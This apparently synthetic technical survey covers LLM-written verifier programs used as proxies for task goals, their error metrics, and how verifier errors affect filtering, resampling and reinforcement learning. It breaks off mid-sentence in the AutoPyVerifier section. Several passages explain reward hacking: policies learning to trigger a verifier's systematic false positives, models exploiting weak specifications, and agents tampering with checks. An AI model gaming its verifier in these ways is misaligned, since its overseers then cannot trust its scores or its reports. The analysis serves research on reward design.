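# LLM-Generated Verifier Programs as Proxies for Hidden Task Objectives

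## What a generated verifier is and how its errors are counted

A generated verifier is a short program that a language model writes to check whether an output achieves the goal of a task. The output might be the answer to a mathematics problem, a change to source code, or the state in which an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) leaves a database. Developers use these programs when they cannot apply the real standard directly because it is secret, costs too much, or exists only as a set of examples marked right or wrong.

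Take an airline customer with a booking from Atlanta to Philadelphia. The customer asks an agent to move the trip to the next day, on the cheapest economy flight, and is happy for any refund to go to the original means of payment. Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, give a model this request as a worked example, together with a function that checks the result. In outline:

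```
def evaluate():
    r = look_up(reservation)
    return (both_expected_flights_in(r)
            and last_payment(r) == original_method
            and r.cabin == "economy")
```

The function runs after the agent has finished. The model then explores the records of another customer, makes up a request for that customer and writes a function of the same kind.

The function only loosely captures the customer's wish. It compares the booking with flight numbers that its author fixed in advance instead of working out which flights are cheapest, so an agent that chose a different pair at the same price would fail. It also reads only one reservation, so an agent that rebooked this trip correctly and then cancelled the customer's other trips would pass. Functions that the model writes itself can be looser still. For an online shop, Llama-3.1-8B (a small open model from Meta) invented a customer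 who wants to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one. The function it wrote checks only whether the order is marked as modified, so an exchange for the wrong item would also pass.

### The goal, the labels and the program

In the airline case, the target objective is what the customer actually wants, including whatever the customer takes for granted. Reference labels, such as a person's verdicts or the results of a benchmark's official test, are the best available record of which outputs meet that objective. The verifier approximates the labels, which leaves one gap between the verifier and the labels and another between the labels and the objective. Researchers usually measure only the first gap.

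The second gap can be large. TauBench, the customer-service benchmark behind the airline example, officially checks whether the agent made the right changes to the database. Zhou and colleagues noticed that an agent that does nothing passes this check on 40% of the airline tasks, and they left those tasks out. It probably passes because the right reply to many of them is a refusal.

Sometimes the labels also come from models. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents simulated personal computers and tasks for training agents. It reports that its generated verifiers agree with the majority of a panel of judge models on 95% of 100 sampled attempts. But the panel included GLM-5.2, which wrote the verifiers, and the pipeline had already sent back for revision any task on which the verifier and judges disagreed. An error shared by the verifier and all the judges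 would not lower the figure.

More formally, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, define a verifier as a function $v(x, y, z)$ with value 0 or 1, where $x$ is the task, $y$ the output and $z$ any values that an earlier step has extracted from the output. Several checks can make up one verifier. In the system of Wang and colleagues, the program receives the initial state of the computer $W_0$, the final state $W$ and the agent's answer $a$, runs $N$ yes-or-no checks and accepts only if all of them pass:

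$$V(W_0, W, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} v_i(W_0, W, a)$$

Under this rule, an extra check can only turn acceptances into rejections, so it may remove wrong acceptances and may also create wrong rejections.

A verifier program differs from an LLM judge, a language model that reads the task and the output and makes a new judgment each time. A judge can assess tone or relevance, which are hard to put into code. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe judges as inconsistent, hard to control and too easily swayed by output that looks plausible, and programs as readable and reliable but narrow. A learned reward model is a neural network that developers train, typically on human preferences, to output a score, and nobody can read its criteria from the weights. A hand-written checker is the same kind of program as a generated verifier, but a person writes it, which takes a lot of work when there are thousands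 of tasks.

A formal proof establishes more than any of these. It shows that a program meets a written specification on every input the specification covers, whereas a verifier usually runs some checks on one output. But someone has to write the specification, and it can be too weak. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tan in which models raised their rate of formally verified programs by exploiting weak specifications, without implementing the intended solutions.

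Some verifiers combine a program with an LLM judge. In *Agent World Model* (2026), code compares the database before and after the agent acts, then an LLM judge reads the result alongside the agent's record and makes the final decision. The judge is there because synthetic environments sometimes time out or fail to update, and a program alone would count these failures against the agent. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) instead treats the program's verdict as final because it is deterministic. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ways a programmatic check can go wrong: it may not run properly, its conditions may leave out part of the task, or the model under test may tamper with it. Determinism is useful because it makes verdicts repeatable, but a deterministic program can still leave out part of the task or, if the agent can edit files, be tampered with.

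### What the author of a verifier knows

The expected quality of a verifier depends largely on what information its author had. At the low end, the author has the task text and access to the environment, but nothing that shows what a correct answer looks like. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models under these conditions. In *EnvScaler* (2026), a model first writes a checklist for the task, then turns each item into a Python function that inspects the final state and is not allowed to change it.

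An author with labelled outputs can run a draft verifier on them and count its mistakes. *AutoPyVerifier* bases its search on this. Programming contests are a richer source of labelled outputs, with large pools of submissions to the same problem that a judge has already marked right or wrong.

The known-correct solution lies in between. *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a method for generating training environments, keeps an environment only if its solution earns full reward under its tests. This check is weak because one model writes the solution and the tests together. If the model misreads the task, both may share the mistake, and the check will pass.

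Zhou and colleagues filter generated verifiers by asking the model for an example solution, which the verifier must accept, and three failure cases, which it must reject. Of the tasks that Llama-3.1-8B proposed, 47.7% came with a verifier that ran, 9.5% had a solution that passed, and 5.2% met every condition. One of the researchers then labelled 50 attempts by hand for each version of the filter. Requiring the solution to pass reduced wrong rejections but increased wrong acceptances, because very lenient verifiers, some of which pass an agent that does nothing, get through this filter more easily than strict ones. When the failure cases were added, the sample contained no wrong acceptances. The samples are small and come from one online shop, but the mechanism is plausible well beyond it. A correct solution can only expose a verifier that is too strict, so a filter also needs wrong solutions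 to catch verifiers that are too lenient.

Many wrong rejections remained, mostly because the instruction left out something the agent needed, such as which order to return. Zhou and colleagues count an agent getting no reward on an impossible task as a false negative. In the stricter sense, a false negative is a valid output that the verifier rejects, so an impossible task cannot produce one because it has no valid outputs.

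### Filtering, feedback and reward

A verifier has three main uses. It can filter outputs, either to build a training set or to select the final answer from several candidates. Its failed checks can go back to the model as feedback for another attempt. Its decision can also serve as a reward that directly shapes how a model learns.

The last of these is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model being trained, called the policy, produces several outputs for a task, and the verifier scores each one. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The updated policy produces the next batch, so errors in the feedback can affect later rounds. Zhou and colleagues mostly use the simplest version, with a reward of 1 or 0, which amounts to fine-tuning the model on the accepted attempts and ignoring the others. With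 this method, a verifier that accepts everything would train the model to imitate all of its own attempts, good and bad. Wang and colleagues use GRPO, a common algorithm that compares attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If every attempt earns the same reward, the difference from the average is zero and the policy learns nothing from that task, which is what happens when a verifier rejects every attempt without partial credit. Wang and colleagues therefore give failed attempts up to a tenth of a point for the share of checks passed.

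### Counting the errors

Every output is either valid or invalid, and the verifier either accepts or rejects it. A true positive (TP) is a valid output that the verifier accepts, and a true negative (TN) an invalid one that it rejects. A false positive (FP) is an invalid output that it accepts, a false negative (FN) a valid one that it rejects. These definitions refer to the target objective, but in practice researchers count against the reference labels. The usual measures follow from the four counts:

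| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all outputs | Share of decisions that are right |
| True positive rate (TPR), or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of valid outputs accepted |
| True negative rate (TNR) | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of invalid outputs rejected |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of accepted outputs that are valid |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
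| Macro F1 | Mean of the F1 above and 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | Average over the accept and reject classes |
| Normalised balanced accuracy | TPR + TNR − 100, in percentage points | 0 for a constant verifier, 100 for a perfect one |

Suppose 30 of 100 outputs are valid and a verifier rejects all 100. It has 70 true negatives and 30 false negatives, so its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0% for the accept class and 140/170, or about 82%, for the reject class, so its macro F1, the average of the two, is about 41%. Its verdicts give no information about which outputs are valid, but only the last column of the next table shows this. The third row is a made-up verifier whose verdicts do give some information, since it accepts 24 of the 30 valid outputs and 21 of the 70 invalid ones.

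| Verifier | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Macro F1 | TPR | TNR | Normalised balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 70 | undefined | 0 | 41 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 30 | 30 | 46 | 23 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly informative | 73 | 53 | 64 | 71 | 80 | 70 | 50 |

The third verifier's accuracy is only three points higher than that of the verifier that rejects everything. Constant verifiers do occur in practice. On a booking-cancellation task, Yin and colleagues found a model-written program that rejected all 7 valid cases along with all 20 invalid ones, giving it 74% accuracy and a normalised balanced accuracy of 0. Their scoring gives no credit in either class for a crash or a timeout, so a verifier that never returns a decision scores −100, below the constant verifiers.

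Why subtract 100 from the sum of the two rates? Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a neat argument, using the same quantity on a scale from −1 to 1 under its older name, Youden's J. If a share $x$ of a model's outputs is valid, the share that the verifier accepts is

$$y = \mathrm{TPR} \cdot x + (1 - \mathrm{TNR})(1 - x)$$

and a true difference $\Delta x$ between two models therefore appears as $\Delta y = (\mathrm{TPR} + \mathrm{TNR} - 1)\,\Delta x$. With the third verifier above, two models that succeed on 30% and 50% of tasks would seem to succeed on 45% and 55%. Half of the difference survives, as a score of 50 implies. With a constant verifier none does.

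Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 cases of choosing one of three judges to rank five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The advantage over macro F1 is modest and applies to ranking models. Somebody filtering a training set needs to know how many of the accepted outputs are bad, so precision is the right measure. But precision depends on the proportion of valid outputs as well as on the program. If 10 of the 100 outputs were valid instead of 30, the third verifier, with its TPR and TNR unchanged, would accept 8 valid outputs and 27 invalid ones, and its precision would fall from 53% to 23%.

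The definitions above treat valid outputs as the positive class. Safety work often treats violations as positive instead, as Collot and colleagues do in one of their examples, and some papers on verifiers likewise treat a detected failure as positive. Under that convention, TPR and TNR swap, a "false positive" is a valid output that the verifier wrongly flags, and precision and F1 become different quantities. The program that rejects everything has an F1 of 0 when valid outputs are positive and 82 when violations are. Macro F1 and normalised balanced accuracy are the same under both conventions.

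## Theory: what error rates imply for filtering and training

Precision, as the previous section noted, depends on the share of valid outputs as well as on the verifier. Call that share $p$, and let FPR be the false positive rate, 1 minus the TNR, with rates written as fractions. Of all outputs, a share $p \cdot \mathrm{TPR}$ is valid and accepted, and a share $(1-p) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$ is invalid and accepted. It follows that

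$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{p \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

If a verifier has a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.05, and half of the outputs are valid ($p = 0.5$), about 93% of the outputs it accepts are valid. This share falls to 61% at $p = 0.1$ and 12% at $p = 0.01$. The verifier still rejects 95% of invalid outputs at $p = 0.01$, but invalid outputs far outnumber valid ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, only 10 are valid, and the verifier accepts 7 of them along with about 50 of the 990 invalid ones.

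The same verifier can therefore be a good filter for easy tasks and a poor one for hard tasks, even though its code and error rates don't change. Its normalised balanced accuracy is 65 in all three cases. The odds that an accepted output is valid are the odds before filtering multiplied by TPR/FPR, which is 14 here. Reaching 90% precision at $p = 0.01$ would require a ratio of 891, which at a TPR of 0.70 means an FPR below 0.08%. A development set with a few dozen invalid outputs is too small to establish that an FPR is that low.

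At a given $p$, precision depends only on the ratio of TPR to FPR, so a verifier with worse balanced accuracy can be the better filter. A stricter program with a TPR of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.01 scores only 29, but its ratio is 30, and at $p = 0.1$ its precision is 77% instead of 61%. It rejects most of the valid outputs, which is fine if generating more of them takes little compute.

This analysis holds the two rates fixed while $p$ changes, but a real verifier's rates may not stay fixed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that, on three sets of programming problems, the FPR rises with the ability of the model that writes the solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the TNR of a verifier working without reference answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator got stronger. A better generator makes fewer mistakes, which raises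 precision, but the mistakes it makes are harder to catch, which lowers precision.

### Resampling until something passes

Suppose a model keeps producing outputs for a given task until the verifier accepts one. More attempts make an acceptance more likely, but the probability that the accepted output is valid, which is the precision, is the same whether it comes first or five-hundredth. The model would almost certainly produce a valid output given enough attempts, but the process stops at the first acceptance, which may be an invalid output.

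Iyengar gives the exact formula. If $s = p \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$ is the chance that the verifier accepts a single output, the chance of ending up with a valid answer after at most $N$ attempts is

$$S_N = \text{precision} \times \left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

which rises with $N$ and levels off at the precision. The same formula applies to drawing all $N$ outputs at once and picking an accepted one at random. For the verifier above on a task with $p = 0.1$, it gives these figures:

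| Attempts | At least one valid output exists | Success if the FPR were 0 | Success with an FPR of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| 5 | 41% | 30% | 28% |
| 10 | 65% | 52% | 43% |
| 50 | 99% | 97% | 61% |

With five attempts, the loss from false positives is two percentage points, and with fifty it is 36. Iyengar proves that the loss is never more than $N$ times the FPR, so a verifier with a low FPR looks almost perfect in a trial with few attempts, which makes small trials a bad guide to large ones. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for verifiers that return a score, showing that it is generally impossible to predict performance at high compute from observations at low compute. The shape of the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR as the acceptance threshold moves, determines the performance.

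The ceiling can prevent a weak model from matching a strong one, however many samples are drawn. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this in *Inference Scaling fLaws* on two benchmarks of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They collected at least 50 solutions per exercise from each model, using the original unit tests as the verifier and much larger test suites for the same exercises to produce the reference labels. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed the unit tests. In several cases, a weak model's passing solutions were correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, so no amount of resampling would let the weak model catch up.

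The argument assumes that attempts at a task are independent and that $p$, TPR and FPR stay the same from one attempt to the next. Giving the failed checks back to the model as feedback can change $p$ and so move the ceiling. Stroebl and colleagues gave every model the same human-written tests and excluded 43 exercises on which those tests rejected solutions that the larger suites accepted, so their verifier had no false negatives. They expected model-written tests to reject some correct programs but did not determine the effect. The formula gives a partial answer. False negatives lower the ceiling whenever they reduce the TPR by a larger proportion than the FPR, and they also use up attempts.

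Resampling makes differences in task difficulty matter more. Suppose $p$ is 0.5 on half of the tasks and 0.01 on the other half. If we draw one output per task and keep what the verifier accepts, 83% of the kept outputs are valid, because most of them come from easy tasks. If we instead resample every task until an output passes, the share falls to 53%, the average of 93% on the easy tasks and 12% on the hard ones. Requiring one accepted solution per task therefore fills half of the training set here from the tasks where the verifier is least reliable.

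Stroebl and colleagues describe the same effect for a user who does not know how hard a task is. Their model uses values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval: 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.87 per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a rate of 0.13. The verifier accepts every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. An acceptance on the first attempt is right about 84% of the time. But a rejection is evidence that the task is hard, so an acceptance is right only 58% of the time on the second attempt and 42% on the third. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the user should give up after two attempts, even if attempts are free.

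Rerunning a deterministic verifier program on the same output does not raise the ceiling, because the program returns the same verdict every time. A vote among different verifiers can help, but Iyengar shows that, with many candidates, a majority vote raises the ceiling only if it improves the ratio of true to false acceptances. If most verifiers share a mistake, the vote will repeat it. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight LLM judges. Several verifiers written by one model from one task description could easily have the same problem, because they may share a misreading of the task.

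### Reward when errors depend only on validity

Training uses the verdicts differently. Suppose every valid output has the same chance of acceptance, TPR, and every invalid output has the same chance, FPR, whatever else is true of it. Let $v$ be 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid v] = \mathrm{FPR} + J v, \qquad J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

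This equals TPR for a valid output and FPR for an invalid one. $J$ is the normalised balanced accuracy divided by 100. The average reward over the policy's outputs is $\mathrm{FPR} + Jp$. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation to model faulty rewards.

When GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, the FPR cancels, leaving an average of $J(1-p)$ for valid outputs and $-Jp$ for invalid ones. If $J$ is positive, training makes valid outputs more likely. If $J$ is zero, as with a constant verifier, both averages are zero and training favors neither kind. If $J$ is negative, the verifier accepts invalid outputs more often than valid ones, so training makes invalid outputs more likely.

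Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation of motion. In its simplest form, the share of invalid outputs $b = 1 - p$ changes as

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, b^2 (1-b)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive as long as the policy produces both kinds of output, so the sign of $J$ alone decides whether the invalid share shrinks to 0 or grows to 1. On this account errors change how fast a policy learns but not where it ends up. (A policy that never produces a valid output has $b = 1$ and stays there, however good the verifier.)

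El Mansouri and colleagues prove that errors in the reward make training settle at a strictly lower success rate. This is compatible with Rad and colleagues' result because the two analyses treat the KL penalty differently. Developers often add this penalty to discourage the policy from drifting away from the model it started as. El Mansouri and colleagues keep the penalty fixed, so a weaker reward signal moves the policy less far from that starting model. Rad and colleagues derive their result without the penalty, and when they add it, training also settles at an intermediate point. In both analyses, a verifier with positive $J$ still improves the policy. Real training runs stop after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning usually produces a worse final model with or without the penalty.

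Dividing rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the average gap between valid and invalid outputs from $J$ to $J/\sigma$, and verifier errors affect both $J$ and $\sigma$. If $q = \mathrm{FPR} + Jp$ is the share of outputs that earn a reward, then $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. A perfect verifier would give a gap of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. For the verifier with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.05, $J$ is 0.65. At $p = 0.5$ its gap is 67% of the perfect one, close to what $J$ alone suggests, but at $p = 0.01$ it is only 28%. On a hard task a perfect verifier rewards few outputs, so $\sigma$ is small and dividing by it widens the gap. False positives make rewards more common, which raises $\sigma$ and removes most of that increase.

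False negatives do much less damage here. A verifier with a TPR of 0.65 and no false positives also has a $J$ of 0.65, yet at $p = 0.01$ it keeps 80% of the perfect gap. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the training steps needed is reasonable for moderately difficult tasks. On hard tasks, the slowdown also depends a good deal on whether the errors are false positives or false negatives.

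### Errors that depend on the output

The discussion of $J$ so far assumes that verifier errors are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is valid, and systematic if it also depends on the task or on other features of the output. For example, a verifier makes systematic errors if it accepts any answer that contains a certain word or rejects correct answers in an unusual format.

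A policy can learn only from what rewarded outputs have in common, so it can learn to trigger or avoid a verifier's systematic errors but not its random ones. If the verifier passes a wrong answer at random, it will probably reject a near-identical answer next time, and random errors in both directions cancel over many attempts. If it passes every wrong answer that contains a certain word, training makes that word more common. Similarly, if it wrongly rejects a certain format, the policy can learn to avoid that format.

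By this definition, a deterministic program makes only systematic errors. The airline verifier from the previous section, for example, misses the cancelled trips every time. A policy may not exploit every such error. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. An error that depends on an incidental feature of the task that the policy cannot influence may act much like a random one.

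A small calculation shows how much the distinction matters. It uses the same verifier on a task with $p = 0.1$, but the verifier is now deterministic and always accepts the same 70% of valid outputs and the same 5% of invalid ones. Rad and colleagues show that one form of KL-regularised training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that depends on its reward. The probabilities of all accepted outputs therefore grow by the same factor, whether or not the outputs are valid, and rejected outputs become less likely relative to them. The rows below show the policy as the weight of rejected outputs relative to accepted ones falls to a tenth of its original value, then to a hundredth, then to zero.

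| Relative weight of rejected outputs | Share accepted | Share valid | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 36% | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 93% | 57% | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 100% | 61% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

With systematic errors, this kind of training stops at 61% valid outputs, whereas with random errors at the same starting rates it would continue towards 100%. The 61% is the verifier's precision on the policy's first outputs, so the ceiling is the same as for resampling. $J$ still gives the direction of learning at each moment, but the policy changes $J$ as it learns, until the verifier accepts every output and training no longer changes the policy. $J$ barely moves while the accepted share rises from 12% to 57%, so an early check would not reveal the problem. False negatives do no lasting harm, because the policy shifts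 to valid outputs that the verifier accepts.

Real training can go better or worse than this, since a neural network generalises from one output to similar ones. If a trigger is easier to learn than the task, invalid outputs that contain it can grow faster than valid ones. Egashira and colleagues propose two quantities for anticipating the outcome. One is how often the trigger appears before training. The other, the conditional advantage, measures whether outputs with the trigger tend to be better or worse than average by the true standard:

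$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that output $y$ would have under a perfect verifier. If $C(t)$ is positive, rewarding the trigger also rewards much correct work. If $C(t)$ is negative and the trigger is common, the reward directly opposes the task. If $C(t)$ is negative and the trigger is rare, the correct part of the reward can eliminate the trigger before it spreads. An average error rate doesn't reveal either $C(t)$ or the trigger's frequency, and in their experiments a verifier that wrongly accepted strictly fewer outputs than another led to a worse final policy. Computing $C(t)$ requires reference labels and a guess at the trigger, which is a serious limitation when nobody has anticipated the errors.

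### Searching harder

Systematic errors also do more harm as the search for a high-scoring output widens, even without training. A verifier's score for an output is the output's true quality plus some error. The highest-scoring of a handful of candidates is probably a good one, but thousands of candidates will include some with large errors in their favour, and picking the highest score tends to select those.

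Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, measured this in a very small program-synthesis test. Each task hides a four-step program built from six operations, such as adding 1 or squaring. A candidate program's true quality is the share of eight input-output examples it reproduces when run. The verifier is a ridge regression, a simple linear model, that predicts this quality without running the candidate. It uses the candidate's length and counts of its operations and neighbouring pairs of operations. The researchers fitted theverifier for each task on 1,000 random programs of known quality, so it was a learned scorer and not a program written by a language model.

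They define soundness at $N$ as the average true quality of the verifier's favourite among $N$ candidates, divided by that of the candidate that the true standard would pick. Over 60 tasks it fell steeply:

| Candidates searched | 1 | 16 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The value at one candidate is 1.00 by definition, since there is nothing to choose between. It later falls partly because the denominator grows. A wider search finds better programs, so the average quality of those selected using the true standard rose from 0.08 to 0.83. But the quality of the programs selected using the verifier also fell in absolute terms, from a peak at around 512 candidates to 0.10 at 2,048, while their verifier scores kept rising.

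That absolute drop did not recur in a larger replication by Reddy M and Karmakar, with about ten billion possible programs. The quality of the regression's choices levelled off, while a stronger verifier built from decision trees kept finding better programs up to 4,096 candidates. Relative to the true standard, both still declined from 0.94, the regression to 0.32 and the stronger verifier to 0.59. The safer conclusion is that a flawed scorer wastes a growing share of the search. Whether more search makes the result worse depends on the scorer and the space of candidates.

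If quality and score follow a joint normal distribution with positive correlation $\rho$, the expected gain from picking the top-scoring candidate is $\rho$ times the gain from picking with a perfect verifier, for any number of candidates. Adding candidates then raises expected quality more slowly than it would with a perfect verifier, but never lowers it, because the error in predicting quality from the score is independent of the score. In the replication, the regression's correlation was about 0.50, but it achieved only 0.32 of the possible value, so its errors must have been concentrated among the candidates it scored highest.

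If a generated program only accepts or rejects, there is no score to maximize, so under random sampling the success rate levels off at the program's precision and does not fall. This is not guaranteed for a program that returns a score, such as the share of checks passed, or for either kind once the search optimizes against the verifier. In the small test, Reddy M and Karmakar also ran a search that repeatedly altered a program and kept the change that scored best. It reached a quality of 0.87 when it optimized for the true standard. When it optimized for the regression's score, that score reached its maximum within about 15 steps, while true quality stayed at 0.18 for the rest of the run.

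## Search experiments: learning a verifier from labelled outputs

The theory above assumes a verifier's error rates are fixed, but a developer with labelled outputs can try to lower them by choosing or rewriting the code. Writing a verifier then becomes a search for the code that best agrees with the labels. That agreement is only a proxy for accuracy on unlabelled outputs, so the warning about searching hard against a flawed score applies here too.

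### SPADE: choosing from a pool of functions

*SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) is about LLM pipelines, in which a developer writes a prompt template once and a model runs it on many inputs, for instance to tell each user of a film service why a film would suit them. The model doesn't always follow its instructions, so developers want assertions, which are functions that inspect a response and return true or false. Each assertion is a verifier for a single property.

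It is hard to know which properties matter, so SPADE infers them from the prompt's version history. If a developer adds a 100-word limit to the template, earlier responses were probably too long. GPT-4 goes through every change between versions, lists the criteria it implies and writes Python functions to check them. For a vague criterion such as conciseness, the function may ask an LLM whether the response meets it, so some of the assertions are LLM judges called from Python.

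This produces far too many functions. For nine pipelines GPT-4 wrote 416, between 15 and 106 for each. A response passes a set of functions only if every function accepts it, and in each pipeline at least one function rejected everything, either because it crashed or because it demanded something that no response contained. The full pool was therefore a constant verifier. Shankar and colleagues describe a chosen set $F'$ by two rates:

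$$\text{Coverage}(F') = \frac{\text{invalid outputs rejected}}{\text{all invalid outputs}}, \qquad \text{FFR}(F') = \frac{\text{valid outputs rejected}}{\text{all valid outputs}}$$

Coverage is the TNR under another name. FFR, the false failure rate, is 1 minus the TPR, so coverage minus FFR gives the normalised balanced accuracy. The selection step looks for the smallest set that meets a target for each:

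$$\text{minimise } |F'| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Coverage}(F') \ge \alpha, \quad \text{FFR}(F') \le \tau$$

This is an integer linear program, an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each function. It is NP-hard in general, but a standard solver took at most about a second for pools of this size. The simpler method of filtering functions one at a time fails because the FFR of a set can be as high as the sum of its members' FFRs. In the largest pipeline, which suggests outfits, 67 functions each rejected no more than 25% of the good responses, but together they rejected 88%.

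The smallest set can leave out useful checks because the labelled sample misses many kinds of failure. Each pipeline had only about 75 labelled responses, of which 34 on average were bad. A correct check on length, for example, looks useless if every response in the sample is short enough. A second version of SPADE therefore minimises $|F'| + |G|$, where $G$ contains the functions that are neither chosen nor subsumed by a chosen one. One function subsumes another if every response that passes the first also passes the second. For example, a check for a JSON list with at least two elements subsumes a check for a JSON list of any length. GPT-4 decides which functions subsume which, and on average 82% of the pairs it named were correct.

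The results below are averages over the nine pipelines, with $\alpha$ at 0.6 and $\tau$ at 0.25. The first row shows the result of keeping every function whose own FFR is at most 25%.

| Selection | Functions kept, of 416 | Coverage | FFR | Normalised balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function at a time | 235 | 99.7% | 31.6% | 68 |
| Smallest set | 18 | 75.1% | 12.2% | 63 |
| Smallest set with subsumption | 168 | 92.7% | 10.3% | 82 |

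Shankar and colleagues report that the third method had 14% fewer assertions and a 21% lower FFR than the first, where both figures are differences in percentage points. The relative fall in FFR was two thirds, which is larger than their summary suggests. But they scored the methods on the same labelled responses they used to guide the selection, so meeting the two targets there is weak evidence about performance on new responses. They also used ChatGPT to generate the inputs for six of the nine pipelines.

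SPADE can only choose among functions that GPT-4 has already written, and it has to infer from the prompt what the developer cares about. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reduces the guesswork with a tool called EvalGen. The user edits the list of criteria before a model writes any code, then marks outputs good or bad while the model writes several candidate functions for each criterion. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that agrees best with the user's marks.

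The researchers compared EvalGen and SPADE on 100 product descriptions written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. EvalGen caught 73% of the bad descriptions with four functions, while SPADE caught 49% with nine. Both wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones, so their normalised balanced accuracy scores were 34 for EvalGen and 10 for SPADE. On 84 extracts from medical calls, both scored 23, though EvalGen needed three functions and SPADE five. None of these scores is high. EvalGen used only 16 labelled outputs per pipeline, while SPADE had all the labels. However, the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria, and two of them had also labelled the outputs, which probably helped EvalGen.

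Shankar and colleagues observed a further problem, which they call criteria drift, when nine practitioners tried EvalGen. Marking outputs changes people's criteria for marking them, and some participants went back to revise earlier marks. This can affect any method that learns from labels, because early labels may follow a standard that the labeller has since abandoned.

Other work has focused on what to check. *PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,087 prompts written by developers and 12,623 associated criteria. Small models fine-tuned on this collection proposed criteria that matched the reference lists better than GPT-4o's did, by about 21% in F1. However, GPT-4o had drafted the reference lists, and the benchmark does not test whether code written from the criteria would agree with any labels. *AutoMetrics* (2025) includes a method that starts from rated outputs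 instead of a prompt. A model compares high- and low-scoring examples, suggests how they differ and writes a Python scoring function. If the function crashes, a model repairs it once, but there is no such repair for a function that runs and gives wrong scores.

### AutoPyVerifier: rewriting the functions

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's AutoPyVerifier repairs wrong verdicts. It starts from a development set of tasks, outputs and labels, and a written description of what the labels mean. The documentation published with its code gives a toy example about the equation $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$, in which an output with the roots 2 and 3 has the label 1 and an output with the roots 1 and 6 has the label 0.

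A language model reads the description and some labelled examples and writes up to three different sets of checks. Each set is a short Python module. It declares what every check is for and which context fields it needs, defines one function per check, and ends with an aggregation rule that combines the results into a verdict. The instructions rule out network access, reading files and running other code. They also tell the model not to copy development-set labels into the code or rely on matching an exact correct string.

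Context fields are values such as the final answer, the equations in a solution or a piece of JSON. A separate LLM call extracts them before the checks run, so the checks don't have to parse free text. The call receives the task, the output and the field names, and returns a value for each field, or null if it cannot extract one reliably. Because an LLM does the extraction, only part of the verifier is deterministic. The LLM can misread an output, and although its instructions forbid it to judge whether the output is correct, such a judgment could still influence the values it returns.

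The default aggregation rule accepts an output only if all checks pass. The model may write a different rule, for example one that requires three essential checks and treats the rest as optional. Under such a rule, adding a check can also turn rejections into acceptances.

The search arranges the candidate sets in a directed acyclic graph, that is, a network of one-way links without loops. The initial sets hang from an empty root, and a link runs from each set to every revised version made from it. (Since each revision starts from one existing set, the graph is in practice a tree.) At every step the search expands the set $n$ with the highest acquisition value:

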